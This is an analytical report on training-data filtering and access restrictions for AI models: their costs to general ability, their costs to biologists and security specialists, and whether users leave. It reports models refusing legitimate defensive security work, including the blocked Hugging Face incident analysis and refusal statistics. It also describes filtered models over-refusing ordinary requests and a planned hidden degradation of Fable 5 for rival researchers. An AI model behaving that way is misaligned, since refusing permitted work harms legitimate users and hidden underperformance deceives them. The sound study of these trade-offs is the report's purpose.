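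Rathi and Radford trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown". This is the computing used to train a filtered model, divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Blanking out medical tokens produced a 7,000-fold slowdown in their largest model, which means that 7,000 hours of filtered training would achieve only as much on medical text as one hour of unfiltered training. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, so the same 7,000 hours would match about 233 hours of unfiltered training.

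The model's predictions change less than these ratios suggest, because prediction error falls slowly as computing increases. Suppose the error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing and the exponent is only illustrative. A 7,000-fold slowdown then increases the error by about 56% (7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56), and a 30-fold slowdown increases it by about 19%.

Filtering nevertheless severely worsened answers to medical questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models common health questions and had another AI model grade the replies. With token filtering, the replies were three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten to twenty times less correct, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. One reply described bone cysts as a type of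 bacteria. Another was fluent but suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Document filtering did less damage.

The same models showed no major decline in following everyday instructions unrelated to medicine. Their scores did not noticeably fall on exams in the humanities, the social sciences, or science and engineering outside biology and medicine. In this experiment, a model could become nearly useless in one large field without a visible effect on distant fields.

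### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering did slightly reduce the largest model's biology scores, as one would expect for the subject closest to medicine. They also compared the two kinds of filter in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the training text. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology. Chen and colleagues also found losses in related subjects when they made their weapons filter too aggressive, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

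A more recent experiment found larger losses in subjects close to the excluded one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again excluded medicine and treated biology as the neighbour to preserve, using models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer rather than its accuracy. Small models often choose at close to chance with or without filtering, so accuracy can miss a decline that the probabilities show. The table gives the increase in error on this measure for their largest models, compared with no filtering.

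| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Token filtering damaged medicine much more than the other kind of filter did, but for both, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. This is less favourable to token filtering than the earlier comparison, which measured how well the models predicted biology articles. The ratio is rough because the biology and medicine questions come from different tests. Still, a loss this large suggests that the reduction in biology scores may have seemed "slight" partly because the test was not very sensitive.

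The last row shows that the proportion isn't fixed. Glarou and Jaggi took some of the medical documents that the filter had removed and, every fifty training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting them. The damage to biology was then only about a seventh of the damage to medicine, and the method was more selective in larger models. Subjects far from medicine lost slightly more than with filtering alone. The method may help developers who want a deep exclusion without losing a neighbouring field, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a model of commercial size.

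DETER also suggests that an exclusion may not last long. After ordinary document filtering, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens were not enough to close the gap. The two experiments measure different things, which probably explains much of the difference. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves its predictions, but it needs longer to learn the particular facts that an exam asks about.

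Results from filtering medicine may also overstate how much general ability a model would lose from the exclusions developers actually want, because medicine is an enormous subject that overlaps with nutrition, psychology and much of everyday life. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of all the training text. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed less than a tenth of the documents, and the team also released a model whose filter removed under 1% of the web pages. A narrow filter does less damage to general ability, but it is also more likely to leave in enough text for the model to learn the subject anyway.

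How much harmless text a filter has to remove depends largely on the accuracy of its classifier. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks even faintly suspicious. That worked in their experiments, particularly for larger models, but it also lowered performance overall. Models are therefore likely to lose more ability outside the excluded field when even experts disagree about which passages are dangerous.

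A developer can repair some of this damage by adding harmless text from the neighbouring field, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its replacement documents. The version with replacements lost almost nothing on MMLU. But the paper's claim of no general damage covers only abilities outside biology, and a biologist choosing between models would also want to know how well each one handles biology.

### Side effects that test scores miss

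Filtering can change how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on token-filtered data, with the filtered tokens blanked out, refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

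These refusals of harmless requests would be a serious loss for customers with no interest in medicine, and the exam scores did not reveal them. The problem appeared in one experiment with a fairly small model, and better refusal training might fix it. But people abandon general-purpose assistants that refuse harmless requests, so a developer should check for this problem before concluding that an exclusion has no side effects.

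Small losses can also matter more in long tasks than in exams, and customers increasingly use models as agents for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and filtering lowers the chance of success at each step from 99.5% to 99.3%. That difference would barely change a multiple-choice score, but the chance of finishing the task would fall from 61% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, which would reduce the effect. None of the experiments above tested agents, and the *Deep Ignorance* models had not even been trained as assistants.

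Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering data from one field can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another. Researchers still understand little about which documents give a model which skills. For example, a model may learn some statistics or experimental design from a paper on the spread of a disease. If it can learn the same skills from many other documents, removing the paper won't weaken them. Results so far suggest that this is usually true of general skills, but the tests cover a small part of what people use models for.

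### Whether the results hold for large models

The largest model with published results is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. They trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same cut, to stop refusing questions, and then compared the two. The models performed similarly on general tests and on biology, where the researchers had expected gpt-oss to do worse.

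A large model lost no measurable general ability, but it apparently didn't lose the biology either, so the result is almost no evidence of how much general ability a model would lose in a successful exclusion. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Halving a dataset also differs from removing a subject, because a model that sees half of the biology papers may still learn most of the facts the papers share.

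Another weakness of the comparison is that o4-mini is not an unfiltered version of gpt-oss. The two models may differ in many other ways, any of which could hide a loss of ability from filtering. Developers rarely train a second large model just to measure a filter's effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes the same gap for Evo 2, a biological model trained without certain viral genomes. Nobody knows how well it would have performed without that filtering. O'Brien finds the OpenAI result hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and Anthropic, and he wants more public research on how the effects of filtering change with scale.

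Filtering seems to work better on larger models, within the range of sizes that researchers have tested properly. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it slowed the learning of medicine more as models got larger. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt.

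A reader who replied to O'Brien's online summary of *Deep Ignorance* argued that a capable enough model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science. For example, someone could ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly, without ever mentioning a bomb. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove much of physics and chemistry or weaken the model's reasoning. If that is right, developers could become unable to exclude a capability effectively without losing much general ability as models improve. The argument is plausible for knowledge that follows from general principles. It is weaker for knowledge that depends on particular experimental results, such as which mutations let a virus spread through the air, because a model can't easily deduce those. The models in these experiments are too small to provide a real test of the argument.

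The loss from discarding text may also grow, because developers' computing power has been increasing faster than the supply of good text. They have to repeat documents or use ones they would once have thrown away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when data are limited and computing power is plentiful, a language model can do best when its training text isn't filtered. The paper studies filters that remove low-quality text, so its result doesn't transfer directly to removing a dangerous subject. But it suggests that harmless documents removed by mistake will be a greater loss to a large developer than they were in the small experiments, which had plenty of other text to replace them.

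Even a slight general loss can be expensive for the developer. In DETER, token filtering raised the largest model's error on general text by 0.06, which would be a 2% increase if the starting error were 3. Under the same illustrative assumption as before, the developer would need 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49 times as much computing to make up for it. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, this would be a strong argument against the filter. Document filtering lowered the error on general text by 0.02 in the same experiment, probably because the model spent more of its training on the text that remained.

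The evidence is thinnest for hacking, where a general loss would matter most commercially. Software development is one of the main uses of AI models, and programmers need to understand security flaws to avoid them. O'Brien would like to know whether a filter can remove offensive hacking without harming ordinary software engineering. He thinks this could be difficult, but says he had thought the same about biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that researchers removed four subjects, including cybersecurity, without degrading general performance. However, they measured performance only by how well the model predicted text, and did not test whether it could write or repair a program.

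## What legitimate users in the excluded field lose

A model's average performance can stay almost the same while a few of its users lose a great deal. Suppose an exclusion halves the quality of the model's work in one field and changes nothing else. Someone who does 2% of their work in that field loses 1% of the model's value, but a security firm that does 80% of its work there loses 40%. If the developer has 990 customers like that person and ten like that firm, the average loss is about 1.4%.

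These numbers are invented, but average exam scores hide losses in a single subject in the same way. If all 57 subjects in MMLU counted equally, halving a model's score in one of them would typically lower its average by less than 1%. A specialist in the excluded field can therefore learn very little from the small general losses in the filtering experiments. Specialists may also matter more to a developer than their share of customers. If each security firm in the example spent 20 times as much as an ordinary customer, the loss weighted by spending would be 7.6%.

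The calculation assumes that tasks are independent of each other, which is often false. A programmer may spend only 2% of the week checking code for security flaws but be unable to release anything until it passes that check. If the model can't help with the check, everything after it is late too. Other users lose less than calculated. A virologist who can attach the relevant papers to a question might spend more time on it but still get most of the answers.

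### Biology

Few users need the pathogen knowledge that a developer would most want to exclude. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released in July 2026, reports progress on tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from spectroscopy data and predicting how a change in a protein affects its function. A chemist or structural biologist can use a model for such work every day without asking how a virus spreads between people.

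Design skills are harder to separate from the rest of biology than facts about particular pathogens. To assess whether a model could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic tests, among other things, whether it can predict which altered versions of the outer shell of a virus called AAV still package genetic material. Gene therapists use AAV to carry genes into patients' cells. A developer that removed this design skill to reduce the risk of weapons would also take it away from gene therapists.

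Experts might mostly lose time. Specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, for Anthropic reported that it did not supply ideas they lacked. Anthropic still expects the model to be useful for the speed and breadth of its analysis. If the same is true of pathogen research, experts whose model no longer knew the subject would have to search and read more but would not lose a source of original ideas. People on the margins of the field could lose more. A hospital doctor with one question about an unusual infection may not know which paper to give the model, or may not notice that its answer is wrong.

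There is very little direct evidence from biologists, and it concerns access restriction rather than exclusion. When a classifier blocks a biology request on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to another model. Since July 2026 that model has been Opus 5, which replaced the older Opus 4.8 and which Anthropic then considered its most capable generally available model for scientific research. A biologist whose request Opus 5 accepts loses only the difference in quality between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's announcement contains no figures on how many researchers this affects or how much worse their results are. A developer that excludes knowledge from a model could offer a similar fallback only if it kept another model that had that knowledge. Measuring the loss properly would require working biologists to do their own tasks with both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a model.

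### Computer security and programming

Finding a security flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a program without one. When someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers have to confirm it, usually by building an input that makes the program fail. CyberGym tests this ability with 1,507 tasks from real open-source software, in which a model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. AI companies treat CyberGym as a measure of hacking ability, but maintainers do the same task when they check bug reports.

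An attacker's next step overlaps less with legitimate work. A crash proves that a bug exists, but an attacker has to turn the crash into control over the program, using code called an exploit. Most programmers never need a working exploit, but penetration testers do, because companies pay them to break in and show how they did it. A software company with more bugs than it can fix also needs exploits to learn which ones an intruder could use.

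Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes three categories of work. By default, the company blocked both work that is almost always harmful, such as writing computer worms, and exploit development, which has some honest uses. It allowed vulnerability detection, where honest uses are common.

Anthropic later used stricter classifiers on Fable 5, then relaxed them for Opus 5 so that every user could search source code for flaws. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), attackers more often work on compiled programs because they lack the source code, while finding bugs in source code is a core part of writing secure software. A classifier can make this distinction because it examines what the user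 submits. Training a model to understand a flaw in source code but not in the compiled version would be much harder, since much of the reasoning is the same.

The overlap also matters commercially. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, more than half of the 28 customer endorsements it published were about programming. Disappointing a few virologists would probably do little harm to a company's business, but an exclusion that made its model noticeably worse at finding bugs would affect a large part of that business.

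### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to weaken the hacking ability of a model it sells to the public. A week before launching Opus 4.7, the company announced that it would limit access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of that model's skill at hacking. Anthropic then disclosed that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" this kind of skill, which means lowering it relative to the model's other abilities. ITPro, a trade publication, reported that the company had actively toned the model down. Anthropic's wording is weaker, since an experiment can fail, and the Opus 4.7 announcement doesn't describe the method or its effect.

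The published CyberGym scores show a small apparent effect. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the flaws on its first try, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*, a security practitioner's blog post, counts the decline as a regression in an ability that attackers and testers depend on. It also notes that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, rose by 10.9 points. These scores alone do not establish that Anthropic held back the hacking skill while programming improved.

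The difference between 73.8% and 73.1% is only ten or eleven tasks out of 1,507. If each task were an independent trial, two equally good models would typically differ by about 1.6 points by chance. The real noise is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but a 0.7-point difference is still too small to interpret.

The test's settings also affected the scores more than the difference between the models did. Anthropic originally reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised the figure to 73.8% after changing the settings to draw out more of the model's ability. Opus 4.7's score of 73.1% would appear to be a 6.5-point gain if compared with the original figure.

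Scores can also fall without any announced attempt to lower them. Opus 4.7 scored 4.4 points lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. The new model improved on another hacking test, in which Anthropic gives it crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asks it to turn them into exploits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports from the original system card that partial success rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, while full success rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Anthropic's later documentation gives the new model's rate of at least partial success as 35.2%, which is lower but still an improvement.

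None of these comparisons can show what the intervention did, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also differ in many other ways. Without the intervention, Opus 4.7 might have scored 74% on CyberGym, which would mean the intervention had almost no effect, or 80%, which would mean it removed a good deal of skill. Anthropic hasn't published the results needed to tell, which would have to come from a version trained in the same way except for the intervention.

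CyberGym may also have been a poor test for detecting an effect. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that a test can hide large differences between models when most of them score close to the maximum. Opus 4.7 was only ten points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but in the Firefox test it produced a full exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's efforts mainly affected exploits, the effect would hardly have shown up in CyberGym scores.

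The access restrictions affected security professionals with ordinary accounts far more than the training plausibly could have. Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% with the default safeguards on. Anthropic can lift those restrictions for professionals who join its Cyber Verification Program.

XBOW, a security company, was nevertheless enthusiastic about Opus 4.7. It sells automated penetration testing, so it resembles the firm that does 80% of its work in the excluded field. Its chief executive, Oege de Moor, called the model a "step change" for the part of XBOW's work in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. On XBOW's vision test, the new model scored 98.5% and the old one 54.5%. Anthropic chose this endorsement for its launch, so it isn't a fair sample of opinion among security firms. But it shows that a specialist can gain more from a general improvement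 than it loses in its own field, and customers usually compare a new model with the one they already have.

### How later models learned the skill anyway

Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training its later models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. In June 2026 it wrote that any hacking skill in Sonnet 5, a smaller model, probably came from the model's general abilities and not from targeted training. Leaving out practice is a much weaker measure than removing knowledge, and these models can clearly still hack. They still show how much hacking skill comes with general improvement and which users lose something when a developer doesn't train for it.

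The results below are from Anthropic's tests with safeguards turned off. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, a model must find a flaw in an up-to-date program without hints and then exploit it. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many stages. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
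|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts ending in a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 and twice as often as its predecessor, although Anthropic had not trained it to find them. This is good evidence that models get better at finding bugs as they get better at programming. Opus 5 also produced 99 exploits on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's two. Sonnet 5 produced none, so general ability makes a large difference among models without targeted training.

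Opus 5 still trailed Mythos 5 at exploitation, and the avoided training may be part of the reason. The two models scored about the same on Anthropic's index of overall capability (160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, with widely overlapping error ranges), but they differed much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the weakness partly to the avoided training. But Mythos models are also larger, and an index that combines many tests can hide other differences.

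Suppose the whole gap did come from the avoided training. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded about 41% less often than Mythos 5, so a penetration-testing firm that used the model for exploits of this kind in 80% of its work would lose about a third of the model's value. A company that used the model only to find flaws in its own code would lose less than 1%. This division of the loss is much better than the overlap between programming and hacking would suggest, because the loss falls mainly on the few customers who need exploits, and a developer could vet those customers individually.

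The comparison is less reassuring about safety, because finding a flaw is also the attacker's first step, and Opus 5 kept that ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 overall. Opus 5 completed one simulation in eight of ten attempts. No one was actively defending the simulated networks, but the institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected companies once it had initial access to their networks. Honest users lost little partly because the model learned most of the skill anyway, so would-be intruders lost little too. Both groups might lose more under a stronger exclusion, but neither the Opus 4.7 announcement nor these results show how much programming ability the model would also lose.

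Honest users may also benefit if an exclusion makes a developer or a government more willing to allow a general release. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 to everyone at the same price as Opus 4.6 while it kept Mythos Preview restricted. When the programmer Simon Willison discussed the lack of exploit training in Opus 5, he hoped the US government would not shut the model down, as it had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time that June. A customer who could not have obtained the more capable model loses less than a comparison of test scores suggests.

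### Recognising harmful material

Some customers also use models to recognise harmful material, which may require knowledge of what that material looks like. For example, a social network that screens posts for abuse needs a model that can interpret insults, and a company that looks for malicious software needs a model with knowledge of how such software behaves.

The best evidence comes from research on toxic text, meaning rude, abusive or hateful writing. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered it out of two large public collections and trained language models on the rest. The models produced less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality instead also made a model worse at identifying toxic text, and made it produce more. The toxicity filter therefore makes a model less useful to forum moderators who need it to detect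 abuse, even though it is an improvement for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic text can make a model easier to control. They trained models of about a billion parameters on data with varying shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text initially produced more of it, but their internal representation of toxicity was also more distinct from those of other concepts. Li and colleagues could then suppress toxicity by shifting the model's internal activity as it wrote. After this correction, the models trained on toxic text offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. By contrast, in Rathi and Radford's token-filtering experiment, the filtered model learned to refuse health questions more readily than the unfiltered one.

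The argument is stronger for habits such as rudeness than for dangerous knowledge. A model can know every insult without doing harm, as long as it doesn't use them. With weapons, the developer worries that someone will extract the knowledge, and Li and colleagues' correction leaves it in the model. Their finding is therefore a better reason to keep the material in a closed model than in an open-weight one, which users can run without the correction.

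It may even apply to Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. On Opus 5, the first check is a probe, a small detector that examines the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. If the model had never learned to distinguish an exploit from an ordinary program, the probe might have less to detect. The loss would matter to a customer who wanted to use the model to spot exploits written by others. It might not matter much for the model's own safety, because the model would presumably also be less able to write exploits.

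Developers can avoid some of this loss by using one model to recognise dangerous material and another to answer the public. In Anthropic's system, for example, the probe sends suspicious requests to a second model trained on examples of harmful hacking conversations. A company could sell a recogniser to moderators and security teams and still exclude the subject from its general assistant. This would not help customers who need recognition and general ability in the same model, such as an investigator who wants an assistant to read a suspicious program and explain what it does.

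Translators similarly need models that can handle toxic words, which may well appear in court testimony or a novel. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on machine translation, warns that a model trained without any toxic text could fail to translate such words correctly, even for someone with a harmless purpose. Its researchers looked instead for pairs of sentences where one language contained more toxic words than the other. Such pairs teach a model to add insults that aren't in the original, and removing them improved translation and tended to reduce the added insults. A narrow filter like this can help ordinary users and still leave specialists what they need, but only if the harmful examples share a feature that the useful ones lack.

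Broad filters can also harm people who have no interest in the excluded subject. Welbl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a list of forbidden words also removes harmless uses of those words, which can leave a model with less text about some subjects. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 in which removing toxic text made models serve minority groups worse, including speakers of some dialects and people whose identities the filtered text often mentioned. A filter for hacking could similarly make a model worse for students whose exercises contain deliberately flawed code, and a developer would have to test the model on their work separately to find out.

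## Whether users actually leave

People who lose something when a developer excludes or restricts a capability don't necessarily leave. They may put up with the loss, do the work by hand, or complain until the developer changes its mind. Clear cases of exclusion in widely used models are rare, and the best known comes from image generation.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that anyone can download to generate images from text. Its training data excluded nude and sexual images. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, founder Emad Mostaque said the company removed them to protect children. He argued that an open model must exclude either children or nudity, because a model that can draw both can combine them.

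Some users accused Stability AI of censorship, and a community project called Unstable Diffusion planned a Kickstarter campaign to fund unrestricted models. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 the following month, but version 1.5 stayed in use.

Anyone who had downloaded version 1.5 could keep the missing capability by not upgrading. Mostaque also pointed out that users could fine-tune the new version on nude images. A company that runs a closed model can retire the old version, and users who want the missing capability would then have to find it elsewhere.

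It is much less clear how many people stayed with version 1.5 because of the filter. Version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, trained on data with far fewer celebrities and artists, so popular phrases such as "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" stopped giving the expected result. Some users suspected the company of removing artists deliberately, which Mostaque denied. Someone who preferred version 1.5 may have had no interest in nudity and instead missed those styles or the prompts they had already learned to write.

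Version 2.1 changed the filter but kept the new component, so its popularity could help separate the two causes. The continued use of version 1.5 suggests the filter wasn't the only reason people avoided 2.0. The evidence is weak because version 2.1 still filtered out some explicit images.

Nudity also differs from most capabilities that a developer would want to exclude for safety, because many people want it from an image generator and can immediately see that it is missing. Few people want detailed pathogen knowledge from a chatbot, for example, and those who ask for it may not realise that the model lacks it.

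### Filtered language models that became popular

OpenAI has filtered the training data of at least two widely used language models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the data that OpenAI's classifiers removed for GPT-4o, which was for a long time the main model behind ChatGPT. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI used the same weapons filters for gpt-oss, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discloses the filtering.

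The filtering didn't stop gpt-oss from becoming one of the most popular open-weight model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By late May 2026, people and programs had downloaded the larger gpt-oss model 37.8 million times, while the next most popular model of similar size had 6.1 million. The smaller gpt-oss model also led its size class, with 68.3 million downloads. Six months after its release, the larger model had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class had at the same age.

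Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly and a company can serve thousands of people from one copy. The counts still make it unlikely that users generally avoid a model because its developer filtered out weapons material, since anyone who wanted an unfiltered model could have downloaded one free from the same site.

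The popularity of gpt-oss is good evidence that announcing a filter doesn't repel the general public, but it doesn't show how specialists would respond to a thorough exclusion. A few thousand biologists could have rejected the model without visibly changing a count of 37.8 million. They may also have had little reason to reject it, since it apparently kept most of its knowledge of biology.

### Hugging Face in July 2026

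The case that critics of safeguards cite most often involved one company and one task. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

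This was access restriction, because the blocked models were almost certainly capable of reading the log, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Fortune (2026) attributed the refusals to an unnamed model from a leading American company. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identified the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

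Another reason Hugging Face gave for preferring GLM-5.2 was that the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys in it, stayed on the company's systems. A security team might choose a local model for that reason even if hosted models never refused its requests. In this case the refusals seem to have been the main cause, because the team tried hosted models first and switched when they failed. But Hugging Face now advises other defenders to prepare a local model before an attack, and it gives both reasons. If they follow this advice, use of open-weight models will grow even at companies that have never been refused.

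Hugging Face was also more able and more inclined to switch to an open-weight model than most companies would be. Its business is hosting such models, it already had the staff and computers to run one, and its chief executive campaigns for wider access to them. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether a small model would be enough for victims who couldn't afford the hardware for a larger one.

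Hugging Face did not abandon American models either. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability, and that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It is known to have switched to a less restricted model for only one urgent task, and it may now use OpenAI's models for similar tasks.

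If the hosted models had instead lacked the capability, they might have accepted the log and misread it, and the team might have lost time before noticing. A security team that knew about the exclusion in advance would therefore have a stronger reason to keep another model ready, but a team that didn't know might keep using the hosted models longer than it should.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed a larger sample of 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, and AI models refused 12.2% of them outright.

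| Kind of task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The wording of the requests probably explains why models refused Hugging Face's requests but not the other requests for log analysis. Campbell found that refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Ordinary logs contain few of these words, while Hugging Face submitted thousands of actual attack commands.

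If the students had taken every refused request to another model, about an eighth of their requests would have moved. The actual share may have been much smaller, because they could also rephrase a request or do without help. Cisco Talos, a security research group, writes that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand. That makes defenders' work harder, but it does not move them to a model with weaker safeguards.

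### Security researchers who divide their work

TechCrunch interviewed several professional security researchers in July 2026 about the limits on American models. According to the French technology site Begeek's summary, the researchers were unhappy with the restrictions but responded in different ways.

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that seemed to change almost daily, even in the programmes for approved users. Thompson said this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components said Anthropic's tools become almost useless once they detect security work, unless the user is in Anthropic's vetting programme.

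CrowdFense's researchers used local models to look for flaws and write exploits because they feared that a valuable flaw could leak from a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. They still used the leading closed models for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. Paolo Stagno, the company's chief technology officer, found the vetting programmes patronising, but that was not why the researchers used local models. CrowdFense would therefore have a reason to keep its most sensitive work away from hosted models even if those models had no restrictions.

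Giuseppe Cali, another of the researchers, used AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but discovered flaws by hand and didn't use AI to exploit them. A model without exploit skills might serve Cali almost as well.

The interviews make it plausible that restrictions cause some displacement among specialists, but they can't show how much, because a journalist writing about discontent has good reason to interview discontented people, and Thompson was partly describing what others do. A simple count of "users who left" would also mislead. It would include CrowdFense's researchers, who kept using a closed model for some of their work and gave privacy as their reason for using another model for the rest.

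Some companies now treat the absence of restrictions as a product feature. On a podcast by the news site CyberScoop, David Slater of the security company Armadin said GLM-5.2 had closed the gap with American models in intelligence, endurance and "willingness", by which Slater meant readiness to be used for attacks. Armadin's platform covers offensive as well as defensive work, so refusals could interrupt much of what it sells.

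### Restrictions and hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions that affected many more people. Its classifiers rerouted questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, along with attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. According to the training company Data Science Dojo, Anthropic expected to reroute requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

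Independent testers found that the restriction affected some subjects far more than others. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a broad set of tests, the older model took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist would therefore hardly be using Fable 5, though an ordinary customer might rarely notice the restriction.

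That biologist could still use the older model, Opus 4.8, which made leaving less attractive. If it was as good as the alternatives, switching to another company would bring no improvement. But if a developer excluded a capability and still offered an older model that had it, the risk the developer meant to remove would remain.

Anthropic handled work on advanced AI systems differently. It planned to make Fable 5 perform worse for people trying to train competing models, without telling them. The affected subjects included language model pretraining and AI chip design. A hidden limit looks much more like an excluded capability to users than a refusal does, because they get a poor answer with no explanation.

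Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", and Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic apologised, admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make any future protections visible.

None of this measures how many users left, and users might respond differently to a safety exclusion that was announced openly. Critics objected that the limits were secret and that they fell on Anthropic's rivals. A company that said publicly that its model lacked detailed knowledge of pathogens would avoid both complaints. The episode does show that customers can change a policy by protesting, without leaving.

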